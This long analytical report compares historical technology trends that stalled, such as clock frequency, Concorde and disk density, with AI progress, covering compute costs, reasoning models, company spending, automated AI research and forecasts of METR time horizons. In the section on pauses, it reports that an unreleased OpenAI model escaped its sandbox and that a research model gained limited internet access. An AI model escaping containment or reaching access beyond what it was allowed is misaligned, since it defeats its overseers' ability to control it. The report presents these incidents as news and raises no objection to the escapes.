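This objection explains only part of the slowdown in particle accelerators. When a proton of 30 billion electronvolts hits a stationary one, most of its energy stays in the motion of the debris, and only about 6 billion is available to make new particles. In a head-on collision between two equal beams, all of the energy is available. Physicists therefore built colliders, and beam energy became a less useful measure. Growth in the energy available for new particles still slowed, from about 40% a year between 1932 and 1960 to about 13% a year between 1960 and 2022, though less sharply than growth in beam energy.

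The same check works for the other cases if we specify a user and the measure that matters to them. The objection holds for someone who runs a large website, because extra cores serve more visitors, but not for a chemist simulating one molecule, who depends on single-thread performance. Airline passengers who cared about fares did well after 1970, but those who cared about travel time did not.

A defender of stacked S-curves who calls the website's measure the real one has to explain why the chemist's doesn't count.

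### What would count against this explanation

A clear counterexample to this explanation would be a performance measure that stalled for a decade although buyers wanted more of it and could buy a legal substitute. The substitute would have to match the old method on everything else, cost no more and need no new suppliers. A larger sample would also weaken the explanation if it showed that substitutes that needed new suppliers usually arrived as promptly as those that didn't.

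Airliner fuel burn is nearly a counterexample. It counts as a continuing trend over the long run, but improvement nearly stopped from 1990 to 2008, which is long enough to be a stall. The manufacturers, airports and much of the technology were already in place. If cheap fuel was the reason, buyers' satisfaction with existing performance can cause a stall by itself, even though it did little to distinguish the trends that bent from those that continued among the nine cases in the table.

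HAMR now has suppliers, and hard disks that use it are in mass production. If the earlier lack of suppliers was the main obstacle, density should grow considerably faster over the next decade than it did from 2012 to 2025. If growth is still only about 10% a year in 2035, the difficulty of making stable small grains was probably more important, and the lack of suppliers only delayed a modest improvement.

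Nine cases can't establish much. If someone scored each factor by tossing a coin for every case, a given factor would have a 1 in 512 chance of matching all nine outcomes. But "new suppliers" has two "partly" scores, which can count either way. If all six factors had two such scores, the chance that at least one would match by luck would be about 5%. The real chance is higher, because five of the nine cases involve computer chips and share many of the same causes.

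The choice of cases and factors affects this comparison more than chance does. Clock frequency and cruise speed are in the sample because they are famous for stalling, and the continuing measures are there because they come from the same industries. The six factors also leave out some possible causes. AI Impacts points out that several of its series flattened during the Second World War, when research priorities changed.

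Knowing the outcome also makes it easy to find a reason for each score. Henderson observes that if X-rays or electron beams had replaced optical lithography on schedule, historians could have explained it as the predictable result of a limit on wavelength. That explanation would have been convincing and used a correct formula, but nobody would have learned that the limit could move.

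## Which of these features does AI progress share?

AI progress has rising costs, like the trends that stalled, but so far it has had a good substitute. When developers slowed the growth of their largest training runs in 2024 and 2025, they began training models to reason at length. The new models ran on the same chips and sold well. No one knows whether another substitute will be ready when reasoning stops improving.

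### AI's component and service measures

A language model's component measures include its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it), the amount of data it learns from, and its training compute (the number of calculations used to train it). Tasks completed and cost per task are service measures because they describe what users get and what they pay for it.

Two common indicators of AI progress are closer to service measures than to component measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would take. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures it mainly on software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, so that people can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

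Neither indicator includes price. If a model costs $10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, a finished task costs $20 on average, plus the time someone spends finding the failures. Another model with the same time horizon might cost $1,000 per attempt. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that METR's graphs of rising time horizons don't show these costs.

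Prices per token (a word or part of a word) don't show how much a model costs to use. If one model's price per token is half another's but it writes ten times as many tokens for the same task, it costs five times as much to use.

### Does each further gain cost more?

A given level of AI performance is getting cheaper each year, while the best available performance is getting more expensive. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with scores on three tests, which covered graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software bugs. Among the most cost-effective models, the price of a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. The cost of running the best model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

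The price of a calculation can fall while the cost of the best score rises. If the price of a calculation falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many calculations, the new best score costs ten times as much as the old one.

Scores on the science questions improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held price constant, so about half of the progress accompanied higher spending. The effect was much smaller for mathematics and software. The science result is uncertain because holding price constant made no difference among the seven models that set new records. The software estimate uses 13 data points and doesn't rule out that prices rose.

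Concorde fares stayed high for 27 years, whereas a new AI capability doesn't stay expensive for long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI model that can copy the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. Two years later, the same work would cost $500 if prices fell tenfold a year, or $2,000 if they fell fivefold a year.

In AI training, each further gain of the same size also takes much more effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that ECI rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. A tenfold increase therefore adds about 15 points (6.5 × 2.3), and the next 15 points require another tenfold increase.

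This relationship has held over many orders of magnitude, so high costs are not new in AI. The index kept rising because developers kept multiplying their computing power and improving their algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 each year since 2010, and that algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. The table uses these figures to show roughly how fast the index would rise if one source of growth ended. It assumes computing gets 30% cheaper each year, the figure Gundlach and colleagues use.

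| What happens | ECI points gained a year |
|---|---|
| Compute and algorithms keep improving at past rates | 16–18 |
| Spending stops growing, but chips get cheaper and algorithms improve | 9 |
| Compute stops growing, but algorithms improve | 7 |
| Compute stops growing, and algorithms stop improving as a result | 0 |

If spending stopped growing, progress would slow by about half, which is roughly what happened to single-thread performance after 2004. The scenario in the last row is a real possibility. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach's finding that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. If so, developers need more compute to benefit from better algorithms, and the two sources of growth could end together.

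### How long can spending keep growing?

Spending on AI computing can't grow at its recent rate for many more years. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. If this cost keeps growing 3.8-fold a year, it will reach an annual rate of about $1 trillion in the first half of 2029 and about $15 trillion two years later, roughly half of the American economy's current output.

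Anthropic has signed agreements worth up to $807 billion for computing power, chips and data centres over the next decade, according to a New York Times tally quoted by The Indian Express. Some of the agreements are conditional. The full amount averages about $81 billion a year, or 4.5 times the rate in early 2026. That would cover little more than one further year of growth at the recent pace, although the company can sign more agreements.

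Investors have become more cautious. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes a global selloff in technology shares and higher borrowing costs. Some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from roughly $2 trillion a week before. But the company isn't short of money yet. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand.

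Physical supplies may also fall short. Cunningham and colleagues name electricity as a possible limit on computing power, and disk makers already can't meet AI companies' demand for storage.

### How reasoning took over from larger models

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge amount of text (pre-training), then train it further on narrower goals (post-training). Since late 2024 they have relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. This also teaches the model to use a long chain of reasoning well before it answers, so users can get better results by letting it run longer.

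The switch made pre-training much less important for a while. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a developer who had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on post-training. OpenAI could therefore make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 on many tasks, such as coding, while probably using less compute for the final training run.

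That was a sharp change, because earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Yet the capabilities index kept rising. Claude Opus 4.8 came out within a year and a half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scores 16 points higher on it.

Pre-training hadn't stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses eight models that Meta released in 2024 to estimate how much a larger training run should help, and finds that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as expected. The problem was its cost. *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes, lists OpenAI's prices as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which were 15 and 10 times the prices of the older GPT-4o. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than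 a smaller Anthropic model.

Like Concorde, GPT-4.5 was impressive but cost much more to use than its rivals. But airlines that gave up supersonic flight had to accept slower aircraft, whereas OpenAI's next flagship was both cheaper to train and more capable than GPT-4.5.

### Is this the multicore switch again?

AI progress has clear similarities to the end of rising clock frequencies. In both cases, one component of performance levelled off because pushing it further had become a poor use of resources, and engineers began using their chips differently.

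Switching to reasoning models was much easier for users than switching to several cores was for programmers, who had to rewrite their software. Users can usually ask a reasoning model the same questions as before, though the answers take longer and cost more.

Still, some users may be like the chemist whose simulation couldn't use more cores. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could improve very quickly at such tasks while progress elsewhere stays slow. An index made of benchmarks, which also need checkable answers, could then overstate the gains for people who use AI for other tasks.

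Part of the gain may also have been a one-off, like the gain from returning to shorter pipelines after 2004. Reinforcement learning used so little compute at first that AI developers could increase that compute many times over without adding much to the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would go from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months.

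For this reason, Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that such growth couldn't last much more than a year and that companies would return to larger training runs. It is hard to check whether they did, because the companies have published little about their training compute since 2024.

### Are the substitutes too expensive?

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that both substitutes for larger models, longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning, take a lot of compute. He cites a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Letting the model reason 100 times as long raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concludes that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much compute. OpenAI's later chart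 for its o3 model shows a similar slope.

Ord then estimates how much more compute it would take to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, for which OpenAI had used about 100 times as much pre-training compute. Older studies suggest that the same gain takes about 1,000 times as much compute when the model runs. By Ord's rule, reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as that, or 1,000,000 times as much compute.

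Such increases were feasible only while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. The table shows how each tenfold increase changes the total.

| Reinforcement learning as a share of pre-training compute | Increase in total training compute |
|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.1-fold |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8-fold |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5-fold |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2-fold |

xAI suggested in July 2025 that its Grok 4 model had already reached 100%. Ord expected one or two more jumps in reasoning ability after GPT-5 before this route became too expensive. Developers would then have to rely on longer reasoning, and users pay for that every time they run the model.

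Epoch AI agrees that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer reasoning, but doubts that the cost will persist. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI concedes that costs may start to fall more slowly, because very small models may never become good at general work and benchmarks may overstate their abilities.

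Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold figure weak evidence. Ord read it from a few points on a chart without numbers on one axis, and better methods can change the slope. In one experiment at a much smaller scale, a newer reinforcement learning method improved more than twice as fast with extra compute as an older one.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Ord's related claim that the hourly costs of frontier AI agents are rising. It compared the cost of using a model for a task with the cost of paying a person to do it. The ratio of model cost to human cost at each model's 50% time horizon had not increased from one leading model to the next. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

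Comparing a model's cost with a person's matters because larger tasks use more compute. Suppose a model spends $10 on a task that would cost $100 to give to a person, and its successor spends $100 on a task that would cost $1,000. The successor spends ten times as much, but each model costs a tenth of what a person would. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* treats only a rise in cost relative to a person's as buying performance with longer reasoning.

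Redwood Research's result is good evidence that rising costs haven't driven the growth in time horizons. Epoch AI's point about falling prices is less relevant to a stall. Lower prices bring existing capabilities to more users, much as the 747 brought ordinary flights to more passengers, but they don't by themselves raise the best performance. If Ord is right about reinforcement learning, AI could keep getting cheaper while its best performance improved more slowly.

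### Will buyers pay for better AI?

Buyers are spending far more on AI than they ever did on Concorde. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the first half of 2026 it was $16.29 billion, 14 times as much as a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 over the past year, up from about 950. Existing customers spent around nine times as much as they had the year before.

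These sales nearly cover the company's costs. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but most of that was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value. The operating loss was $693 million, so the company spent about $1.04 for every dollar of revenue. British Airways' profits on Concorde, by contrast, left out the cost of the aircraft.

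Cunningham and colleagues, however, call Anthropic an outlier and put revenue growth at AI companies at around threefold a year. Anthropic's five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. Mowshowitz reports that growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up.

It is also unclear how much customers benefit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Some of today's spending may be experimentation, like the options airlines once took on Concorde. But those airlines withdrew before flying the aircraft, whereas Anthropic's customers have bought more of the product after using it.

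### Do cheaper models weaken the frontier?

Customers who are satisfied with last year's AI performance can now get it for much less. Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offered the best value at low and medium prices. Proprietary models mostly led only at the highest scores. As in several trends that stalled, AI customers can therefore choose a cheaper option instead of better performance. If most did, companies would have less money for the next large model.

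Cheaper AI models depend on the frontier, though, because developers often improve a small model by training it on the reasoning of a large one. Many small models need a better large model to learn from, whereas subsonic airliners could become cheaper without Concorde. Less investment at the frontier would eventually slow progress in cheap models too.

### Did reasoning models need new suppliers?

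Developers trained and ran reasoning models with existing chips, data centres and language models, so they needed few new suppliers. This was a large advantage over superconducting processors, which needed their own factories. CMOS mainframes got a similar advantage from the personal computer industry.

The main new requirement was a supply of tasks for reinforcement learning and software to check the answers. According to Epoch AI, how fast developers can build these is a limit on post-training. This limit may become a bigger problem as developers move from mathematics and coding to work that is harder to check.

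The next method might not fit existing suppliers so well. A new algorithm that runs on today's chips could spread within months, but if it needed a different kind of chip, that chip would first have to compete with those already made in enormous numbers.

### Pauses, laws and local opposition

Safety pauses have so far delayed AI training by weeks, while the American ban on supersonic flight over land has lasted more than 50 years. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The company paused again in September, after a research model gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on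 1 October.

A company that paused for 11 days every three months would lose about 12% of its training time. That would slow progress a little but wouldn't cause a stall. OpenAI also kept some restrictions after it resumed training. It no longer allows internet access during frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

Anthropic has also slowed down at least once. It disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express.

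Competition limits how far any company will slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development of advanced models. But Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that, apart from letting outside evaluators work inside the company, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require developers of advanced models to manage and report certain risks. None of these laws bans training or selling a more capable model. A binding limit on capability or training compute would be much closer to the supersonic ban.

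The closest parallel to the protests over sonic booms is local opposition to data centres. According to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite, this opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over the past three years were worth $85 billion, about a tenth of the maximum Anthropic alone may spend under its agreements. Developers can also move a data centre to another town, whereas an airline can't avoid flying over land between New York and Los Angeles.

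### AI that does AI research

None of the stalled trends had a close equivalent to AI systems that do AI research. Chip designers long used computers to design better computers, but people still did most of the research, and faster computers didn't solve the heat problem. If AI took over enough of the research, better models could speed up the search for the next substitute.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would sustain an acceleration by itself, without any growth in human researchers or computing power. Their condition is

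return to research × productivity gain per ECI point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is 1. Each additional ECI point then has to raise research productivity by 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

They estimate that the actual productivity gain is no more than about 9% per ECI point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and models had gained 16 ECI points since the first coding agents came out. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) is about 1.09), whereas 15% per point would have required a gain of more than ninefold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

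The result is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, and Cunningham and colleagues list widely different estimates of it. The next table varies this rate and keeps their other assumptions.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, a gain of 9% would be enough. But METR's survey of technical workers found productivity gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or about 2–4% per point over the same 16 points. The condition therefore holds only if both the algorithmic estimate and Anthropic's own productivity figure are near the top of their ranges. Cunningham and colleagues are probably right about the present, though they also expect the gain per point to keep rising.

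The laboratories' other figures show a similar trend. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models from 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

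None of these figures measures how much faster research is going. Code output can rise because the code is longer, and a larger share of compute shows only that researchers use the agents more. The companies also have a commercial interest in the answer. Mowshowitz describes automated AI research as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be brief. If half of a model's training cost comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it can't, making the first process free would only halve the total cost. Amdahl's law describes the same limit on the speedup from adding processor cores. Experiments could be another bottleneck, because they accounted for most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and a faster researcher still has to wait for results.

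A chart of AI progress may not show whether feedback has become strong enough for improvements to amplify one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a model that this can start before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be fast without it, for instance because spending is growing.

### How AI scores on the six factors

A worse substitute and a need for new suppliers were the factors that best separated the stalled trends from the others. Neither was present in AI's recent change of method to reasoning models. One success is weak evidence about the next change, so the table has separate scores for reasoning models and their eventual successor.

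| Feature | Score for AI | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Steep cost | Shared | Each further 15 ECI points takes ten times the effective compute |
| Worse substitute: reasoning models | Not shared | They outperformed larger models and needed less training compute |
| Worse substitute: the next method | Unknown | No method has yet shown that it can take over from reasoning |
| Satisfied buyers | Not shared | Anthropic's existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year before |
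| Cheaper route | Shared | The price of a fixed benchmark score falls 5–10 times a year |
| New suppliers: reasoning models | Not shared | They used existing chips and data centres |
| New suppliers: the next method | Unknown | It may or may not run on today's chips |
| Law | Not shared | Pauses lasted weeks, and no law bans more capable models |
| AI research by AI (no match in the old cases) | Unknown | The feedback is probably too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger |

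## How often do trends stall, and can a stall be seen in advance?

Stalls are common in the few samples that exist, and they are hard to predict from past performance alone. People who understood the physics or the costs often predicted a limit correctly, but they were bad at predicting when a substitute would be ready.

### Base rates

AI Impacts looked for plateaus in 11 series, including land speed records, bridge spans and the efficiency of steam power plants. It found 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21 years on average. Fourteen of the plateaus lasted at least ten years. Only one series, the performance of fibre-optic cables, had no plateau that long.

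The periods of progress add up to about 460 years, so a long plateau began about once in every 33 years of progress, or roughly 3% a year. At that rate, a trend that is still rising has about a 26% chance of entering a long plateau within ten years.

The true rate for commercial technologies could be quite different. AI Impacts judged the plateaus by eye, and many of its series are records for a single feat, such as the longest bridge or the highest crewed flight. Some of the series come from its earlier search for sudden jumps in technology, which may favour records that stood for a long time and then were broken by a wide margin. AI Impacts also didn't check whether substitutes were available, so its figures can't be used to estimate how often trends stall despite them.

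The series show that a trend can stall even after rapid recent progress. Lasers raised the record for artificial light intensity by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, but the record then stood for 19 years.

### Irregular steps

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues used a more systematic sample. They recorded the best product on sale each year for 25 technologies in six markets, including lamps, computer displays, printers and car batteries, for a total of 804 technology-years. They argue that technologies improve in irregular steps with flat periods between them, rather than along a smooth curve.

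The model estimates that the average wait between steps was 1.25 years for magnetic storage but almost 20 years for incandescent lamps. Four of the 25 technologies had average waits of more than ten years, and three of those were lamps.

Sood and colleagues then held back the last five years of data, 2005 to 2009, and compared several ways of forecasting them. The table gives the median error on a logarithmic scale and the equivalent factor. A factor of 1.27 means that, typically, either the forecast was 27% higher than the actual figure or the actual figure was 27% higher than the forecast.

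| Forecast | Median error | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth | 0.45 | 1.57 |
| S-curve (logistic) | 0.27 | 1.31 |
| No change at all | 0.24 | 1.27 |
| Steps and waits | 0.20 | 1.22 |

Forecasts that assumed no progress were more accurate than those that assumed exponential growth. Adding information such as a technology's age and its number of competitors reduced the error of the exponential forecast to 0.30 and that of the step model to 0.13.

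Five years is a short test, though, because a technology that improves once a decade will usually show no change in that time. Over thirty years, a forecast of no change would be badly wrong. Sood and colleagues also followed each technology separately, so a flat period for one technology doesn't necessarily mean that the best performance available to buyers stalled. For example, liquid-crystal displays overtook the older cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, fell behind again, and overtook them for good in 2001. A buyer who wanted the sharpest screen could switch each time.

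### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, are more confident about extrapolation. They collected the costs or prices of 66 technologies and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. Many of these are industrial chemicals, but the sample also includes transistors, hard disks and solar panels. They describe each technology with a random walk with drift:

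y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. A bad year has a permanent effect in this model, because the next year starts from the worse level and improves at the usual rate without catching up. The late generation in the example near the start of this report follows the same pattern.

Forecasts therefore get worse the further ahead they look. If the shocks are independent, the average squared error after τ years, measured in units of one year's squared noise, is roughly

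τ + τ² / m

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. (With very few data points the error is somewhat larger.) The first term comes from shocks that accumulate, and the second from having estimated the average rate imperfectly. A 20-year forecast from five yearly changes gives 20 + 80 = 100, so its typical error is ten times one year's noise. With 33 yearly changes, it is about 5.7 times.

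To test this, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, each using only data from before the forecast period. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Good and bad years tended to come in runs.

They applied the corrected model to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year to $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their parameters give a median forecast of about $0.15 per watt for 2030, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.20. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

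The same parameters imply about a 15% chance that, over the first ten years, the price would fall at less than a quarter of its earlier rate. Many people would call that a stall. In the model it is due entirely to chance, because a random walk includes no physical limits.

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but say that breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. Their sample is not a full test of this claim, because they left out the 13 technologies without significant improvement, including nuclear power, and some of these might have improved briefly and then stopped. They also found some evidence that progress was slower than predicted in forecasts more than 11 years ahead. Occasional stalls would produce this pattern, but few of their series are long enough to check.

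### How long a stall takes to show in the data

The random walk also suggests how long someone watching only the chart would need to recognise a stall. Suppose progress stops completely. The gap between the forecast and the actual cost grows in proportion to the number of years, while the effect of random shocks grows with its square root. The gap eventually stands out, and it is twice the typical noise after about

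4 × 1.9 × (yearly noise / yearly improvement)² years.

The factor of 1.9 allows for good and bad years coming in runs. Solar panels had yearly noise of 0.15 and improvement of 0.10 on the logarithmic scale, so a complete halt would take about 17 years to distinguish from noise. Technologies that improve faster also tend to be noisier, but the noise increases less than proportionally. A halt in a technology that improves by 30% a year would take a little over five years to detect, according to the relationship Farmer and Lafond fitted across their sample.

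Engineers recognised the stall in clock frequency sooner than that because they also knew what was causing it.

### What people forecast for the trends that stalled

Forecasts for the trends in this report were often wrong by a large factor.

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Intel: 10 GHz processors by 2011 | The record is 6.2 GHz in 2026 |
| Kryder's law, applied from 2005: about 133,000 gigabits per square inch by 2016 | About 2,130 in 2025 |
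| Disk industry, 2014: 10,000 gigabits per square inch by 2025 | About 2,130 |
| Seagate, 2009: HAMR drives in 2010 | Volume shipments from about the end of 2024 |
| Concorde's British manufacturer: 200 to 250 sales | 14 entered airline service |

Clock frequency had to grow only about 15% a year, half its previous rate, to get from 3.8 GHz in late 2004 to the 10 GHz that Intel forecast for 2011. A forecaster who had allowed for that much of a slowdown would still have been far too optimistic.

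Kryder's law holds that disk density rises a thousandfold every 10.5 years, which means doubling about every 13 months. Sood and colleagues found that the law didn't fit even the history of magnetic storage, where density had doubled every 28 months on average.

Some charts also made forecasts look like evidence that a trend was continuing. *Microprocessor Clock Speed*, the source note for a chart in Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, lists historical data for 1976 to 1999 and figures from the semiconductor industry's 2002 roadmap for 2001 to 2016. About a third of the years on the chart were still in the future when the industry published the roadmap.

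### Who saw the stalls coming?

Chip engineers had some warning that heat would become a problem. *Prospects for Computing Beyond CMOS* (Theis, 2007), a talk by IBM's director of physical sciences research, includes a chart of the power used per square centimetre by transistors of different sizes. Smaller transistors leak more current, and the chart marks the point where air cooling becomes expensive. Theis credits the chart to a 2002 article, published two years before Intel cancelled its fastest Pentium 4.

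In an October 2007 talk, Theis showed the actual trend in clock speed next to an extrapolation made in 2004, and he attributed the gap to cooling costs. At 30% growth a year, clock speed would have passed 8 GHz by then. He also predicted that engineers would keep improving silicon chips for at least another ten years, and they did.

The speed of a single program is a rare case in which performance data gave warning of a stall. Ekman and colleagues had noticed the slowdown by 2004, but the National Research Council's tests showed none until about then, so those scores alone would have given no such warning.

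Manufacturers' own estimates were enough to show, without a theory of technological progress, that airlines might refuse to buy supersonic airliners. Even before Congress ended funding for Boeing's project, the company's figures implied a price per seat three times that of a 747.

Disk makers knew about the limit on grain size early, since Seagate was already promoting heat-assisted recording in 2002, but they underestimated how long the substitute would take. Between 2009 and 2018, Seagate's planned launch date moved back by ten years. A launch date that slips by about a year every year is a much better warning than a smooth chart of past density, and customers could see it without understanding the technology.

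However, warnings of a limit are often wrong, as they were for optical lithography. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives two examples from outside the chip industry. United Nations forecasters repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters expected the same of growth in solar power installations. Both trends mostly continued.

Alexander picked examples in which people predicted the end of a trend too early, while the table above lists trends that stalled when people expected them to continue. Neither collection shows which mistake is more common.

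### The dispute over AI's time horizons

Alexander's third example is a forecast about AI. Ge and colleagues fitted a single S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025. They put the inflection point, where the curve is steepest, at 6 June 2025. METR had also tried an S-curve but found an inflection point far in the future.

A standard S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the fit implies that time horizons would never exceed twice their June 2025 level. METR's January 2026 table gives 214 minutes for GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection. If the curve passed through that point, its ceiling would be at most 428 minutes, or about seven hours.

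Alexander replies that the next model released was already well off the curve. METR later estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. But the estimate would have to be more than twice the true value for the true value to fall below a seven-hour ceiling.

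The fitting method helps explain the low ceiling. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, so the last few models largely determine the shape of the curve. A 10% error for a model with a 160-minute time horizon is 16 minutes, which adds 256 to the total, while a curve that gives 8 minutes for a 4-minute model is off by a factor of two but adds only 16. METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, which treats a 10% error the same at any length.

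The S-curve had a much lower squared error in minutes than METR's exponential, 27 compared with 340. Ge and colleagues concede that this comparison isn't fair, because the two methods minimise different errors. They also measured the fit on the same models they used to draw the curve.

### Why early data can't fix a ceiling

Even a better method couldn't have found the ceiling reliably, because the early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential, whatever its ceiling. The table compares three curves that all start at 1 and double about once a year at first.

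| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 15.8 | 16 |
| 6 | 39 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 72 | 204 | 256 |
| 10 | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |

In year 4, the two S-curves differ by only 13%, although one has ten times the ceiling of the other. If each measurement could be off by 25%, nobody could tell them apart. By year 8 the difference is obvious, but by then the lower curve has completed most of its growth.

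A few high or low measurements near the end of the series can therefore change the estimated ceiling greatly. Ge and colleagues accept that data alone can't rule out either an exponential or a plateau. They say they wanted to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, but their own fitted curve is fragile too. *Position*, the version of their paper for the ICML machine learning conference, keeps the claim that the inflection has passed and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

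### The forecast that the next model didn't break

Ge and colleagues' second model, which has separate S-curves for the language model and for reasoning, is harder to dismiss. They estimate that the language-model curve passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that the reasoning curve would reach its own in June 2026. This forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens.

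A model released in early 2026 couldn't refute that forecast, because the competing forecasts were still nearly the same at that point. By then, time horizons had reached the range where METR no longer trusts its measurements, so the data are too poor to choose between the forecasts where they diverge.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in the rate of progress on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier results on each measure and checked how well they predicted results over the next six months. It then added one more result and repeated the test.

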